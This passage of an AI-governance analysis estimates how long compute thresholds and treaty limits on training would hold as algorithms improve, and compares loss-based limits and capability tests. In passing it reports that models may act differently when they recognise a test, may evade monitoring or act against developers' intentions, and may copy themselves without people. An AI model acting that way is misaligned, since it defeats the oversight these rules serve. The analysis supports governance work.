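Let C be the number of operations it would take to train the dangerous model with today's methods, and L the number that the limit allows. If the requirement falls by a factor of a every year, then after t years it is C / a^t. The limit fails when the requirement reaches L:

C / a^t = L

Taking logarithms of both sides gives

t = log(C / L) / log(a)

If C is 10^27, L is 10^25 and a is 10, for example, the limit lasts log(100) / log(10) = 2 years.

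Scher and Thiergart made a similar calculation for chips. If algorithms became three times as efficient each year, a model that took 10,000 H100s to train in 2022 would take about 1,000 in 2024. If that trend continued, the number would fall to 16, the MIRI draft's cap on unmonitored chips, about six years after 2022.

The table uses 10^27 for C throughout, but only as an example. The largest training runs have probably already passed a tenth of that level. The 16 H100s run for a year at 40 percent of their peak 16-bit speed, which comes to 2 × 10^23 operations.

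| Yearly fall in compute needed | Source of the rate | Years until 10^25 FLOP is enough | Years until 16 H100s are enough | Years added if C is ten times larger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3× | Byrnes's guess for learning algorithms alone | 17.6 | 32 | 8.8 |
| 1.9× | Patel and Han, small pretraining runs | 7.2 | 13 | 3.6 |
| 3× | Ho and colleagues, text prediction | 4.2 | 7.8 | 2.1 |
| 10× | Epoch AI's best guess | 2.0 | 3.7 | 1.0 |
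| 20× | MIRI's expectation for catch-up progress | 1.5 | 2.8 | 0.8 |
| 60× | Top of MIRI's measured range | 1.1 | 2.1 | 0.6 |

The figures for 16 H100s are the years until a group could start a one-year run, so the model would appear a year later. If the chips ran at the faster pace the MIRI draft assumes, they would do 2.5 times as much work, and the group could start 0.8 years earlier at 3× a year, or 0.4 years earlier at 10×.

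### Which rate applies to which case

If nobody has built the dangerous model, the frontier rate applies. Studies that fit an equation to many models mostly give 3× to 6× a year, and Epoch AI's best guess, which includes post-training, is 10×. None of them measures frontier progress cleanly, but 3× to 10× is a reasonable range while research is unrestricted. At those rates, a limit of 10^25 would last two to four years.

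Once someone has built the model, others can catch up faster. At the 20× a year Scher expects, the same limit would last a year and a half. If progress is really fast, Epoch AI writes, then soon after the leading models can help a novice develop a bioweapon, novices might have enough compute to train such a model themselves. If the original model took 10^26 FLOP, a group with 16 H100s could start its own training run about two years later.

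The catch-up rate could also be lower than 20×. In MIRI's study, Scher treats the slower fall in the cost of running models as slight evidence for this. The rate also depends on access to existing models. Scher argues that estimates should include distilled models, because developers will normally use existing models to help train new ones, but he mentions a report that Anthropic cut off OpenAI's employees from its Claude models. If a developer kept a dangerous model entirely to itself, rivals would know that such a model was possible but couldn't train on its outputs. Their rate would probably be between the frontier rate and 20×.

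How long a limit lasts also depends on who built the model first. In the exchange under MIRI's study, Shah suggested measuring the rate of catching up with Llama or Grok separately from the rate of catching up with GPT, Claude or Gemini. If a wasteful developer trained the first dangerous model, the compute it used would overstate C. A more efficient developer might match that model within weeks using a tenth of the compute, even if methods had hardly improved.

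If governments also restrict research, progress would be slower, but nobody has observed the rate under a ban. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) uses rates of 1.5× a year for software and 1.06× for hardware under the MIRI draft, compared with 3× and 1.37× today. These numbers come from correspondence with the people who wrote the draft, who want to stop progress in algorithms and hardware completely. Rahman, who also works at MIRI, thinks a partial slowdown is more realistic. If software improves 1.5× a year, a limit of 10^25 would last 11.4 years.

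That rate depends on the research ban working. Barnett found that compute caps alone probably wouldn't slow algorithmic progress much, and that doubling or halving the cap would make little difference to which past innovations were possible. Without a ban, the 1.9× a year from small pretraining runs is a better guide, though it leaves out post-training. At 1.9×, the limit would last 7.2 years, about four years less than at 1.5×.

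There is also an argument that a cap would slow research far more than this. The formula treats a as constant, which may be wrong if researchers can't keep increasing the compute they use for experiments. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* uses a standard economic model in which progress depends on experimental compute and ideas may get harder to find. If experimental compute stays level, that model becomes

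dA/dt = k × A^(1 − β)

Here A is efficiency relative to today, k is its initial growth rate (the natural logarithm of a), and β determines how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is zero, efficiency grows by the same factor every year, as in the simple formula. If β is larger, the growth rate falls as A rises, and the limit lasts

t = ((C / L)^β − 1) / (β × ln a)

Suppose methods have to become 1,000 times more efficient before the limit fails, and efficiency starts out growing 3× a year. The limit lasts 6.3 years if β is zero, 9 years if β is 0.1 and 21 years if β is 0.3. If β is 1, efficiency rises by the same amount each year instead of the same factor, and the limit lasts about 900 years.

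The 900-year figure is not a sound basis for planning, because the model treats experimental compute as the only limit on research, and many of the past innovations in Barnett's catalogue took very little of it. Whitfill and his co-authors also accept that their model would fail if AI systems began to speed up research without needing more experimental compute. But the calculation gives some reason to think that progress under a cap would slow over time instead of continuing at a fixed rate.

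### How sensitive is the answer?

The formula depends on the logarithm of C, so even a very large error in C may change the answer by only a few years. If C is 1,000 times larger than expected, the limit lasts three years longer at 10× a year and 6.3 years longer at 3×. An error in the other direction could leave no time at all, because a limit of 10^25 has already failed if C is really 10^25.

The uncertainty about *a* is just as serious. Epoch AI's 80 percent range is 2× to 50× a year. With *C* at 10^27, a limit of 10^25 would last 6.6 years at the bottom of that range and 1.2 years at the top. If *C* could also be anywhere from 10^26 to 10^29, the limit could last from seven months to 13 years.

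Barnett thinks governments would probably need some restrictions on research to restrain AI for more than a few months. A few months is shorter than any duration in the table, but the formula gives that result if the limit is only slightly below the compute a dangerous model needs. If the gap is threefold instead of hundredfold, the limit lasts one year at a rate of 3× per year and less than six months at 10×.

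The formula is most sensitive to a when progress is slow. Slowing progress from 60× to 20× a year adds less than half a year to how long a limit of 10^25 lasts, while slowing it from 1.9× to 1.3× adds more than ten years. A treaty would try to achieve these low rates, but there is the least evidence about them.

Hardware matters when money is what limits a group. The same budget buys more computing power each year, so the gap closes from both sides:

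t = log(C / L) / (log a + log h)

where h is the yearly improvement in computing speed per dollar. With Rahman's figure of 1.37× for h, algorithmic progress of 3× a year becomes a combined rate of 4.1×.

This affects how soon a single consumer graphics card could train a catastrophically dangerous model, as in Barnett's example. An RTX 5090 can do about 2.6 × 10^21 operations in a year. The table shows how long it would take, if C is 10^27, before a card at the same price could train such a model in a year.

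| Yearly fall in compute needed | If gaming cards stop improving | If speed per dollar rises 1.37× a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5× | 32 years | 18 years |
| 3× | 11.7 years | 9.1 years |
| 10× | 5.6 years | 4.9 years |

Hardware makes little difference unless algorithms improve slowly, when it matters a lot, so a treaty that slowed research would have more reason to restrict new chips as well. With both of Rahman's slow rates, the gaming card would take about 28 years.

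A sudden improvement also shortens a limit's life by more when methods usually improve slowly. A 7× gain, about as large as the one Scher and colleagues attribute to the Transformer, would shorten it by 1.8 years if methods otherwise improved 3× a year, and by 4.8 years if they improved 1.5× a year.

Larger jumps are possible, at least within one company. A chart in Magic's *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026) shows an 11-fold gain between the company's recipes of early 2026 and July, then 24-fold between July and September. Other developers may not have gained anything at the same time, and some of the improvement may have come from methods that larger companies already used in secret. But an outside observer who expected the company to improve at a steady 3× a year would have underestimated its progress between July and September by more than two years.

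### What a year of delay costs

If the rate changes partway, each period closes part of the gap, and the limit fails when the factors from all the periods multiply to C / L.

Suppose governments agree in principle on the MIRI draft's ban on training above 10^24 FLOP, and C is still 10^27, so methods have to improve 1,000-fold before the ban fails. Negotiations take a year, during which research continues at 10× a year. The treaty then begins, and the rate falls to 1.5×. The year of negotiations uses up a factor of ten, which leaves a factor of 100:

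log(100) / log(1.5) = 11.4 years

If the treaty had begun immediately, its limit would have lasted 17 years. Each year of talks shortens that by 5.7 years, because unrestricted research makes as much progress in one year as restricted research makes in 5.7. After three years of talks, the limit would fail on the day the treaty began.

Research could also speed up during the talks. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) quotes a securities filing in which Anthropic said it "may imminently meet" its own threshold for dramatic acceleration. The threshold is overall progress at twice the fastest rate the company sustained before AI contributed much to research, with AI as a plausible cause of the increase. Cotra read an investigation of Anthropic by METR, where she works, and thinks the company has already crossed the threshold.

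If better methods alone doubled the pace of progress, two years of gains would fit into one, so the annual gain a would be at least squared, from 10× to at least 100×. At 100×, the year of negotiations would use up a factor of 100, and the treaty would last 5.7 years instead of 11.4.

This is a pessimistic case. Anthropic's progress isn't the whole field's, and some of the recent acceleration may already be part of the 10× estimate. Cotra and Denain measured a faster fall in OpenAI's pretraining loss, which shows that the pace can change within months but doesn't give a value for a.

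### Testing the MIRI draft's numbers

The table applies the formula to the MIRI draft, again with C at 10^27. The last three columns show how long it would be before a dangerous model needed no more than the stated number of operations.

| Level in the draft | Operations | Time on 16 H100s | At 10× a year | At 3× a year | At 1.5× a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on training | 10^24 | 5 years | 3.0 years | 6.3 years | 17 years |
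| One year on the permitted chips | 2 × 10^23 | 1 year | 3.7 years | 7.8 years | 21 years |
| Start of monitoring | 10^22 | 18 days | 5.0 years | 10.5 years | 28 years |

The ban would fail first. A developer could then train the dangerous model within the legal limit, but would still need either inspectors' approval or more than a year on 16 unmonitored chips. That period would last about eight months at 10× a year, a year and a half at 3×, and four years at 1.5×. In that time, the treaty would depend mostly on inspectors recognising a dangerous run from its code and data, or from early versions of the model.

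The chip cap does not by itself enforce the monitoring threshold, because 16 unmonitored H100s could finish a 10^22 FLOP run in about 18 days and do 20 times as much computation in a year. To make a 10^22 FLOP run take a full year, the draft would have to cap unmonitored computing power at 0.8 H100-equivalents. Governments would then have to track individual H100s, and within a few years probably the best gaming cards too.

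Scher and colleagues accept this. They chose 10^22 partly because hobbyists wouldn't exceed it by accident and because models trained at that scale have seemed harmless so far. They also think that whatever 16 H100s can do in a realistic time can probably go unmonitored. For training runs above the reporting threshold but within the capacity of those chips, the draft relies on people obeying the law, and on whistleblowers and intelligence agencies to catch those who don't.

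The rule on existing models has a similar weakness. The draft bans using more than 10^23 FLOP to further train a finished model. 16 H100s could reach that limit in six months, or in ten weeks at the draft's faster pace.

Runs of this size can already produce a model that predicts text about as well as DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The smaller of Magic's two models reached that level with about 16 times the compute at which monitoring is supposed to start. Nobody suggests that this model could cause a catastrophe, but a group with the permitted chips and Magic's methods could train it in about 290 days without being detected.

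Scher and colleagues set the ban's limit slightly below the 3 × 10^24 FLOP that DeepSeek used to train DeepSeek-V3, partly to leave a buffer for better algorithms. A threefold buffer lasts one year if algorithmic efficiency improves 3× a year, and less than six months if it improves 10× a year. They published the draft in November 2025, so developers can probably already train a model as good as DeepSeek-V3 within the limit. If so, the limit no longer keeps new models below the level they intended, though this doesn't mean the ban has failed, because DeepSeek-V3 was not dangerous.

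They also want the halt to last as long as it takes to make superintelligence safe, potentially decades. They think a pause of five years might reduce the risk substantially but might not be enough. Rearranging the formula gives the fastest rate of progress at which a limit still lasts T years:

a = (C / L)^(1/T)

The table gives this rate for a ban at 10^24 FLOP.

| Compute a dangerous model would take today | For the ban to last 5 years | For 10 years | For 20 years |
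|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 FLOP | 1.6× a year | 1.3× | 1.1× |
| 10^27 FLOP | 4.0× | 2.0× | 1.4× |
| 10^29 FLOP | 10× | 3.2× | 1.8× |

With C at 10^27, the ban could last five years without any slowdown in research if the lower estimates of frontier progress are right. Ten years would require progress of no more than 2× a year, close to the pace in small pretraining runs. Twenty years would require slightly slower progress than the 1.5× that Rahman assumes under the treaty.

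If C is 10^25, the ban would last less than six years even at 1.5×. A value that low seems unlikely for superintelligence, because the largest training runs have probably used at least ten times as much compute without producing it. Barnett also counts a model as catastrophically dangerous if it could substantially help to build a dangerous successor, and 10^25 is more plausible for such a model.

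## Can the limits be revised fast enough?

A weakening limit can still hold if governments tighten it as fast as methods improve. The compute thresholds now in law give little reason to expect governments to keep up. Most would take a year or more to change, and regulators have more reason to raise them than to lower them.

### The thresholds in law

| Rule | Threshold | Who can change it | Status in December 2026 |
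|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 FLOP | European Commission, unless the Parliament or Council objects | In force |
| US Executive Order 14110 | 10^26 | Secretary of Commerce | Rescinded in January 2025 |
| California's SB 53 | 10^26 | State legislature | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | 10^26 | State legislature | Signed in December 2025, takes effect in 2027 |

None of these thresholds bans anything. They decide which developers have to notify a regulator, publish safety plans or report incidents.

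The European procedure is the quickest of the three that survive. The Commission can change the threshold through a delegated act, which is secondary legislation that doesn't reopen the whole law. The Parliament and the Council then have three months to object, and can extend that by another three. With drafting and consultation beforehand, a revision could easily take a year. The Commission can also designate a single model below the threshold as a systemic risk, based on evidence such as its test results or number of users.

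In California, the Department of Technology must review the definition every year from 2027, but it can only recommend a new number to the legislature. The federal executive order was easier to revise, because the Secretary of Commerce could update its threshold at any time. It was also the easiest to abolish, and President Trump revoked it on his first day back in office. Several bills on frontier AI are before Congress, but none has passed.

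Slow revision does little harm to a reporting rule, because at worst some developers escape paperwork for a while, but it does more harm to a ban. European negotiators agreed on a threshold of 10^25 FLOP in December 2023. If the compute needed for a given capability has since fallen 3× a year, a limit meant to cover the same capabilities would now have to be about 4 × 10^23 FLOP, or 10^22 if it has fallen 10× a year.

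### Models above and below the thresholds

By June 2025 Epoch AI had counted more than 30 models above 10^25 FLOP. That year, Iyngkarran Kumar and Sam Manning forecast 103 to 306 such models by the end of 2028, including 45 to 148 above 10^26 FLOP. Regulators would have to oversee all of them, including many no longer near the frontier.

Heim and Koessler give this as a reason to raise a threshold over time. As training gets cheaper, a fixed threshold covers more developers with little money, who find the requirements more burdensome. They would also raise the threshold if regulators learned that the models it covers pose little risk. A regulator could avoid the growing workload by tying the threshold to the largest training run so far. Kumar and Manning estimated that a threshold at a tenth of that run's compute would cover only 14 to 16 new models a year. But this approach wouldn't suit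 a ban, which needs a threshold that falls over time, because the threshold would rise as the largest runs grew.

Some very capable models are already below the European threshold or close to it. Pretraining DeepSeek-V4-Pro took 9.67 × 10^24 FLOP, about 3 percent below the threshold. The model may still count as above it, because a recital in the AI Act includes compute used for fine-tuning and generating synthetic data, and a few percent more would be enough. The updated V4 Flash is a clearer case, because it scored higher than V4-Pro on the Artificial Analysis index, and pretraining the original V4 Flash took only about a quarter of the threshold.

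The American thresholds may miss some frontier models. On 4 December Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, disclosed that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10^26 FLOP to train. Many took far less, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). California also counts compute used for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so a few of these models may cross the threshold. For the rest, the law requires no safety report before release, but Anthropic publishes one voluntarily.

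The rules have also fallen behind a change in how developers use compute. According to Epoch AI's *Three Issues Undermining Compute-Based AI Policies*, pretraining made up 90 to 99 percent of all training compute when the EU drafted its AI Act. Developers now use much more compute for distillation, synthetic data and reasoning, which regulators often leave out of the count. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, warned that new laws in several countries assumed that larger pretraining runs were the path to better AI, just as companies were turning to other methods. Pretraining gains have not faded as this warning implied, since Cotra and Denain found that OpenAI's pretraining loss fell faster in 2026 than before. But Caputo's concern about the laws still holds, because a rule that counts only pretraining misses a growing share of the compute developers use.

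### Who meets a new danger first

Konstantin Pilz, Lennart Heim and Nicholas Brown argued in a 2023 paper on compute efficiency that compute thresholds remain useful even as methods improve. When training gets cheaper, more developers can afford any given capability (the access effect), but every developer can also get more from the compute it has (the performance effect). As others catch up to where the largest developers were, the largest developers move ahead, and they usually discover new capabilities first, including dangerous ones.

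Suppose, as a made-up example, that training a model with a new dangerous capability would take 3 × 10^27 FLOP with today's methods. The leading company can use 10^27 FLOP on a training run, a smaller company can use 10^25, and a group with 16 H100s can do 2 × 10^23 in a year.

| Yearly fall in compute needed | Leading company | Smaller company | 16 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3× | 1 year | 5.2 years | 8.8 years |
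| 10× | 6 months | 2.5 years | 4.2 years |

At 10× a year, regulators who examine the leading company's model have two years before the smaller company can build its own. Pilz and his co-authors want governments to use this time to develop defences, or to intervene in the spread of the most dangerous capabilities. A threshold of 10^26 would be enough for this, because it covers the leading company when regulators need to examine its model.

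The same threshold fails as a barrier. After two and a half years, the smaller company can train the dangerous model without permission, using 10^25 FLOP, a tenth of the threshold. Lowering the threshold to 10^25 in the meantime would delay the company only until methods improved a little more.

A strict cap would also remove some of the early warning. If nobody may use more than 10^24 FLOP, no company can get far ahead of the others under supervision. Every developer able to reach the cap would become able to build a dangerous model at about the same time, and so would anyone with a large enough hidden cluster. The argument by Pilz and his co-authors is therefore a good reason to watch the frontier, but it applies much less once a treaty has stopped the frontier from moving.

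It also assumes that the company with the best model used the most compute to train it. McCandlish's disclosure casts some doubt on that. Anthropic has a great deal of compute but has apparently needed less for a single run than outsiders thought. A regulator looking for the most dangerous model could do better by asking who owns the most chips than by ranking training runs.

### A filter or a measure of risk?

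In 2024, Sara Hooker, who then led the research arm of the AI company Cohere, published a widely read criticism of compute thresholds. She argued that compute is a poor guide to risk because the relationship between the two is uncertain and changes quickly, and that thresholds could soon be obsolete. Heim and Koessler reply that she raises real problems but overlooks that regulators use thresholds mostly as a first filter. Better measures of risk exist, but they take far more work or come too late.

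The two sides disagree less about bans. Heim and Koessler would let compute trigger precautions if a developer can have them removed when tests show they are unnecessary. Hooker's objection is strongest against a ban, which such test results would not lift.

Two points in Heim and Koessler's paper are now dated. They advised regulators to count only pretraining, partly because later training then used little compute. They also expected better algorithms to weaken thresholds gradually, through an "incremental progression of techniques". Magic's 24-fold gain between July and September 2026 was sudden, even if much of it was catching up. Thresholds can still serve as a first filter, which can miss a few models and remain useful.

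### Lowering the limit on a schedule

A treaty could avoid new negotiations by fixing the cuts in advance. If the limit falls by a factor of b each year while the compute needed falls by a factor of a, the limit lasts

t = log(C / L) / (log a − log b)

where C is the compute a dangerous model would take today and L is the limit at the start. With C at 100 times L and methods improving 10× a year, a fixed limit lasts two years. Cutting it threefold every year extends that to 3.8 years, and cutting it tenfold would in principle make it last indefinitely.

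Whoever sets the schedule has to choose b without knowing a, and central estimates of a run from 3× to 20×. If b is too low, the limit still fails, though later than a fixed one would. If b is too high, the limit soon forbids harmless work. Heim and Koessler discuss a more precise alternative, effective compute, which adjusts the number of operations for the quality of the methods. They consider it a better guide to risk but much harder to measure. A schedule makes roughly the same adjustment, but uses a guess at how fast methods improve instead of a measurement.

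A limit that falls on a schedule is still based only on the number of operations in the training run. It doesn't account for sudden improvements in methods, and it has no effect on models trained before the latest cut, which others can download and use to train new models. The burden falls mostly on smaller developers, because each cut brings more of them under the rule, while the largest companies are already covered.

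Cuts also stop helping once the limit is so low that ordinary machines can exceed it. The next table starts from the MIRI draft's ban at 10^24 FLOP and shows how long yearly cuts could continue before various machines could exceed the limit with a year of computation.

| Yearly cut in the limit | 16 H100s | One gaming card, if cards stop improving | One gaming card, if cards improve 1.37× a year |
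|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5× | 4.0 years | 14.7 years | 8.3 years |
| 3× | 1.5 years | 5.4 years | 4.2 years |
| 10× | 8 months | 2.6 years | 2.3 years |

If the limit were cut 3× a year, the draft's inspectors could no longer enforce it after 18 months, because they don't monitor clusters of 16 H100s. Governments could lower the chip cap too, but after four or five years they would have to monitor individual gaming cards. To enforce a limit lower than that, they would have to inspect people's homes or control what home computers can run, and Barnett expects compute-based control to fail at about that point.

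So a schedule adds a few years at the present pace of research. It adds much more if research slows to 1.5× a year, but then even a fixed limit would last a long time.

### Testing what models can do

Capability tests avoid the problem of algorithmic efficiency, because they measure what a model can do however its developer trained it. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes one for biological weapons. Evaluators ask novices to simulate the main steps of an attack, some with the model's help and some without, and measure how much the model raises their success rate. Several developers have published safety frameworks that name capabilities they consider intolerable without adequate safeguards, and they can use tests like this to determine when a model has reached one.

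A government could write such a capability into law and would not need to revise the rule each year. But testing for it requires a trained model, and by then the developer may have made copies that nobody can prove it deleted. Testing early versions during training would help somewhat, but not with abilities that appear late in training or that developers add afterwards.

The tests are also imperfect. Barnett notes that benchmarks often miss important abilities and researchers struggle to translate a score into a level of risk. Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test, and Pachocki expects them to get better at recognising tests as pretraining improves. Heim and Koessler would therefore use capability tests after a compute threshold has picked out the models worth testing.

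Most of the burden of capability testing falls on leading developers and their evaluators, who have to recruit people, run trials and wait for results. A university laboratory with a small model has little to do. But a group training in secret won't submit its model for testing, so capability tests can't replace controls on chips.

### Limits based on pretraining loss

In November 2026 Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed something between a compute limit and a capability test. Leading developers would agree on "common limits" based on pretraining loss and other measurements, and would not cross a limit until they had reached a stated milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. His example of a milestone is a successor to the current practice of reading a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim,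 2026) quotes a passage in which Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities when log-perplexity reaches roughly 0.68 to 0.70, though he doesn't know what they will be.

OpenAI's model that began producing groundbreaking mathematics had a loss of about 0.76. At the pace since February 2026, loss would fall from there to Pachocki's range in about five to six months, compared with around three years at the earlier pace.

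A limit on pretraining loss doesn't have to be tightened when pretraining gets more efficient. If a new method reaches the same loss with a tenth of the compute, the developer reaches the limit sooner and still has to stop there. A METR researcher quoted by Don't Worry About the Vase considers loss a much better basis for pacing than compute, since much of the recent acceleration seems to come from using compute more efficiently. Developers also track loss throughout a run, so they could stop before crossing the limit, which isn't possible with a test of the finished model.

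Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, responded in December with three objections, the first being that loss does not account for reinforcement learning. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) gives the figures, which combine OpenAI's published losses with scores on Anthropic's internal version of Epoch AI's capability index.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
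|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.88 | 137 |

A loss limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, the more capable model. Three successive versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet had nearly identical losses but scored 130, 133 and 140. Kaplan concludes that loss gives a rough minimum for what a model can do, but no maximum.

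His second objection is that developers can cheat. 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026) reports his argument that a developer could change its training so that the loss looks worse while the model is just as strong, and would give up almost nothing by doing so. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, give the extreme example of a model that never uses the letter Z. It could still be extremely capable, but its loss on ordinary text would be infinite because it would give some tokens zero probability. Auditors would notice this trick at once, but they might not be able to tell whether a subtler change was a trick or a normal research decision.

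Kaplan's third objection is that a limit on pretraining alone would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which he thinks is more likely to produce models that act against their developers' intentions. Anthropic uses thousands of training environments, and has evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents. According to Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Anthropic is also concerned that companies could use the waiting time to find better ways to train.

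Larsen and colleagues, AI forecasters at the AI Futures Project, consider that last problem one of the most serious. Research would continue under the limit, and its results would accumulate unused. If methods improved 3× a year for two years, a company that then broke the agreement, or a thief who stole the methods, could immediately train as though they had nine times as much compute. They point out that nearly every way of slowing AI has some version of this problem, and that a delay can still be worthwhile if people use the time well. They also think it plausible that existing pretrained models are good enough for post-training to turn one into a superhuman AI researcher, in which case a loss limit alone would come too late.

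Comparing companies' models is a smaller difficulty. Anthropic's models divide text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's, and each shorter piece is easier to predict. If a model gives a word a probability of 1 in 16, the loss is 2.8 when the word is one token but averages 1.4 per token when it is two, although the prediction is no better. Davidmanheim points out that a naive limit on loss per token would restrict Anthropic sooner than OpenAI. Measuring loss per byte of text, as Magic did, removes most of the difference. Larsen and colleagues think a neutral body could easily prepare a shared test set.

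Kaplan wants developers to keep publishing loss, but also to track the finished model's capability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. Auditors working inside the companies would check the figures. These measures could support a proposal by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that companies wait a set number of days before using a new frontier model for AI research. In late November, Anthropic had already delayed the pretraining of its next model by six weeks.

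The third measure, the share of AI research and development led by AI, might need the most frequent revision. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* estimates that Claude led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1 percent in February. A limit based on this share could be irrelevant at one annual review and overdue by the next.

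Kaplan's set of measures covers more than loss, and Larsen and colleagues see a loss limit as one part of a larger agreement. They still favour adopting the loss limit as it stands, because extending an existing standard would be easier than creating the first one. The burden of either plan falls almost entirely on a few leading companies, which makes agreement simpler. Both plans also depend on those companies' cooperation, because an inspector can estimate how many operations a data centre performed from its chips and electricity use, but must be given the model to measure its loss or capability. Neither plan would constrain a developer using a hidden cluster.

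### Which losses are reversible?

Barnett's *The Closing Window* lists 15 ways governments could lose the ability to restrain AI if they put off a decision, and assesses how hard each would be to undo.

| Reversibility | Ways of losing control |
|---|---|
| Almost impossible to reverse | Better algorithms; new approaches to AI or much heavier use of compute when running models; development of a catastrophically dangerous model; its release; release of models that can survive and copy themselves without people |
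| Difficult | Too many untracked chips; too many chip factories to watch; training across many small clusters; failed restrictions on research; society's dependence on AI; geopolitical changes |
| Reversible | Ways to fool chip monitoring; political influence of AI companies; refusal to accept inspections; weak deterrence |

Most of the reversible problems are political. A government that refuses inspectors this year can admit them next year. The United States and the Soviet Union, for example, came to accept intrusive checks on nuclear sites despite deep distrust. The problems that are almost irreversible involve knowledge or software. Nobody can make researchers forget a published method, so every efficiency gain permanently makes a given compute limit less effective.

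Chips are somewhere in between. Barnett thinks that a government with enough political support could close a few hidden facilities, but that nobody could recover chips that had spread widely to small owners.

He also argues that governments should not expect a clear warning that a limit is about to fail. Nobody can say how many untracked chips would be too many, predict what a model will be able to do before its developer trains it, or tell whether a model could start producing dangerous successors by itself. Governments might learn that a limit had failed only when someone trained a dangerous model.

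Barnett therefore recommends several measures that governments could take before deciding whether to restrict anything:

- Locate existing AI chips, and require new ones to prove where they are in order to function.
- Limit direct sales to small buyers, who could rent computing power from large data centres instead.
- Keep chipmaking equipment out of countries unlikely to accept inspections later.
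- Pay for research on monitoring that can tell training from ordinary use and withstand attack by a state.
- Make developers report capabilities, incidents and chip stocks, with protection for whistleblowers and possibly resident inspectors.
- Begin exchanging information with China, for instance on where large data centres are.

Some of these measures would also make later revisions faster. A regulator with inspectors in the companies could learn within weeks that methods had improved, and with a register of chips it would know which machines a lower limit affected.

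### The cost of acting early

Barnett expects these measures to have only small downsides. That is probably true of reporting rules and information exchange, which governments can repeal if they turn out to be unnecessary. It is less clear for the other measures. A chip that stops working when its location can't be verified is a risk for a hospital or an army that relies on it, and a new target for attackers. If small buyers have to rent computing power, universities lose control over the equipment they use, and a handful of cloud companies gain customers who can't leave. Barnett counts the growing influence of AI companies among the threats to restraint, and requiring small buyers to rent could increase that influence. Controls on chipmaking equipment may also encourage China to develop its own replacements sooner.

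The lack of a warning point is also a weak guide to timing. The same reasoning would have supported early action in 2020, when the largest models were far less capable than today's, and governments can't use it to decide when preparation should turn into a ban. A ban that began ten years too soon would delay useful medicines and other research for no gain in safety, while one that began a year too late might not work at all. How to weigh those errors depends mainly on how likely one thinks a catastrophe is, and measuring compute can't settle that question.

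Early rules can also lock in the wrong measure. According to Don't Worry About the Vase, OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training and reasoning. A treaty written in 2023 to restrict only pretraining would have missed most of that progress, and its members would have had to renegotiate while companies built their plans around the gap. A treaty written now carries the same risk. Registering chips avoids most of this problem, because developers need chips for pretraining, reinforcement learning and running models.
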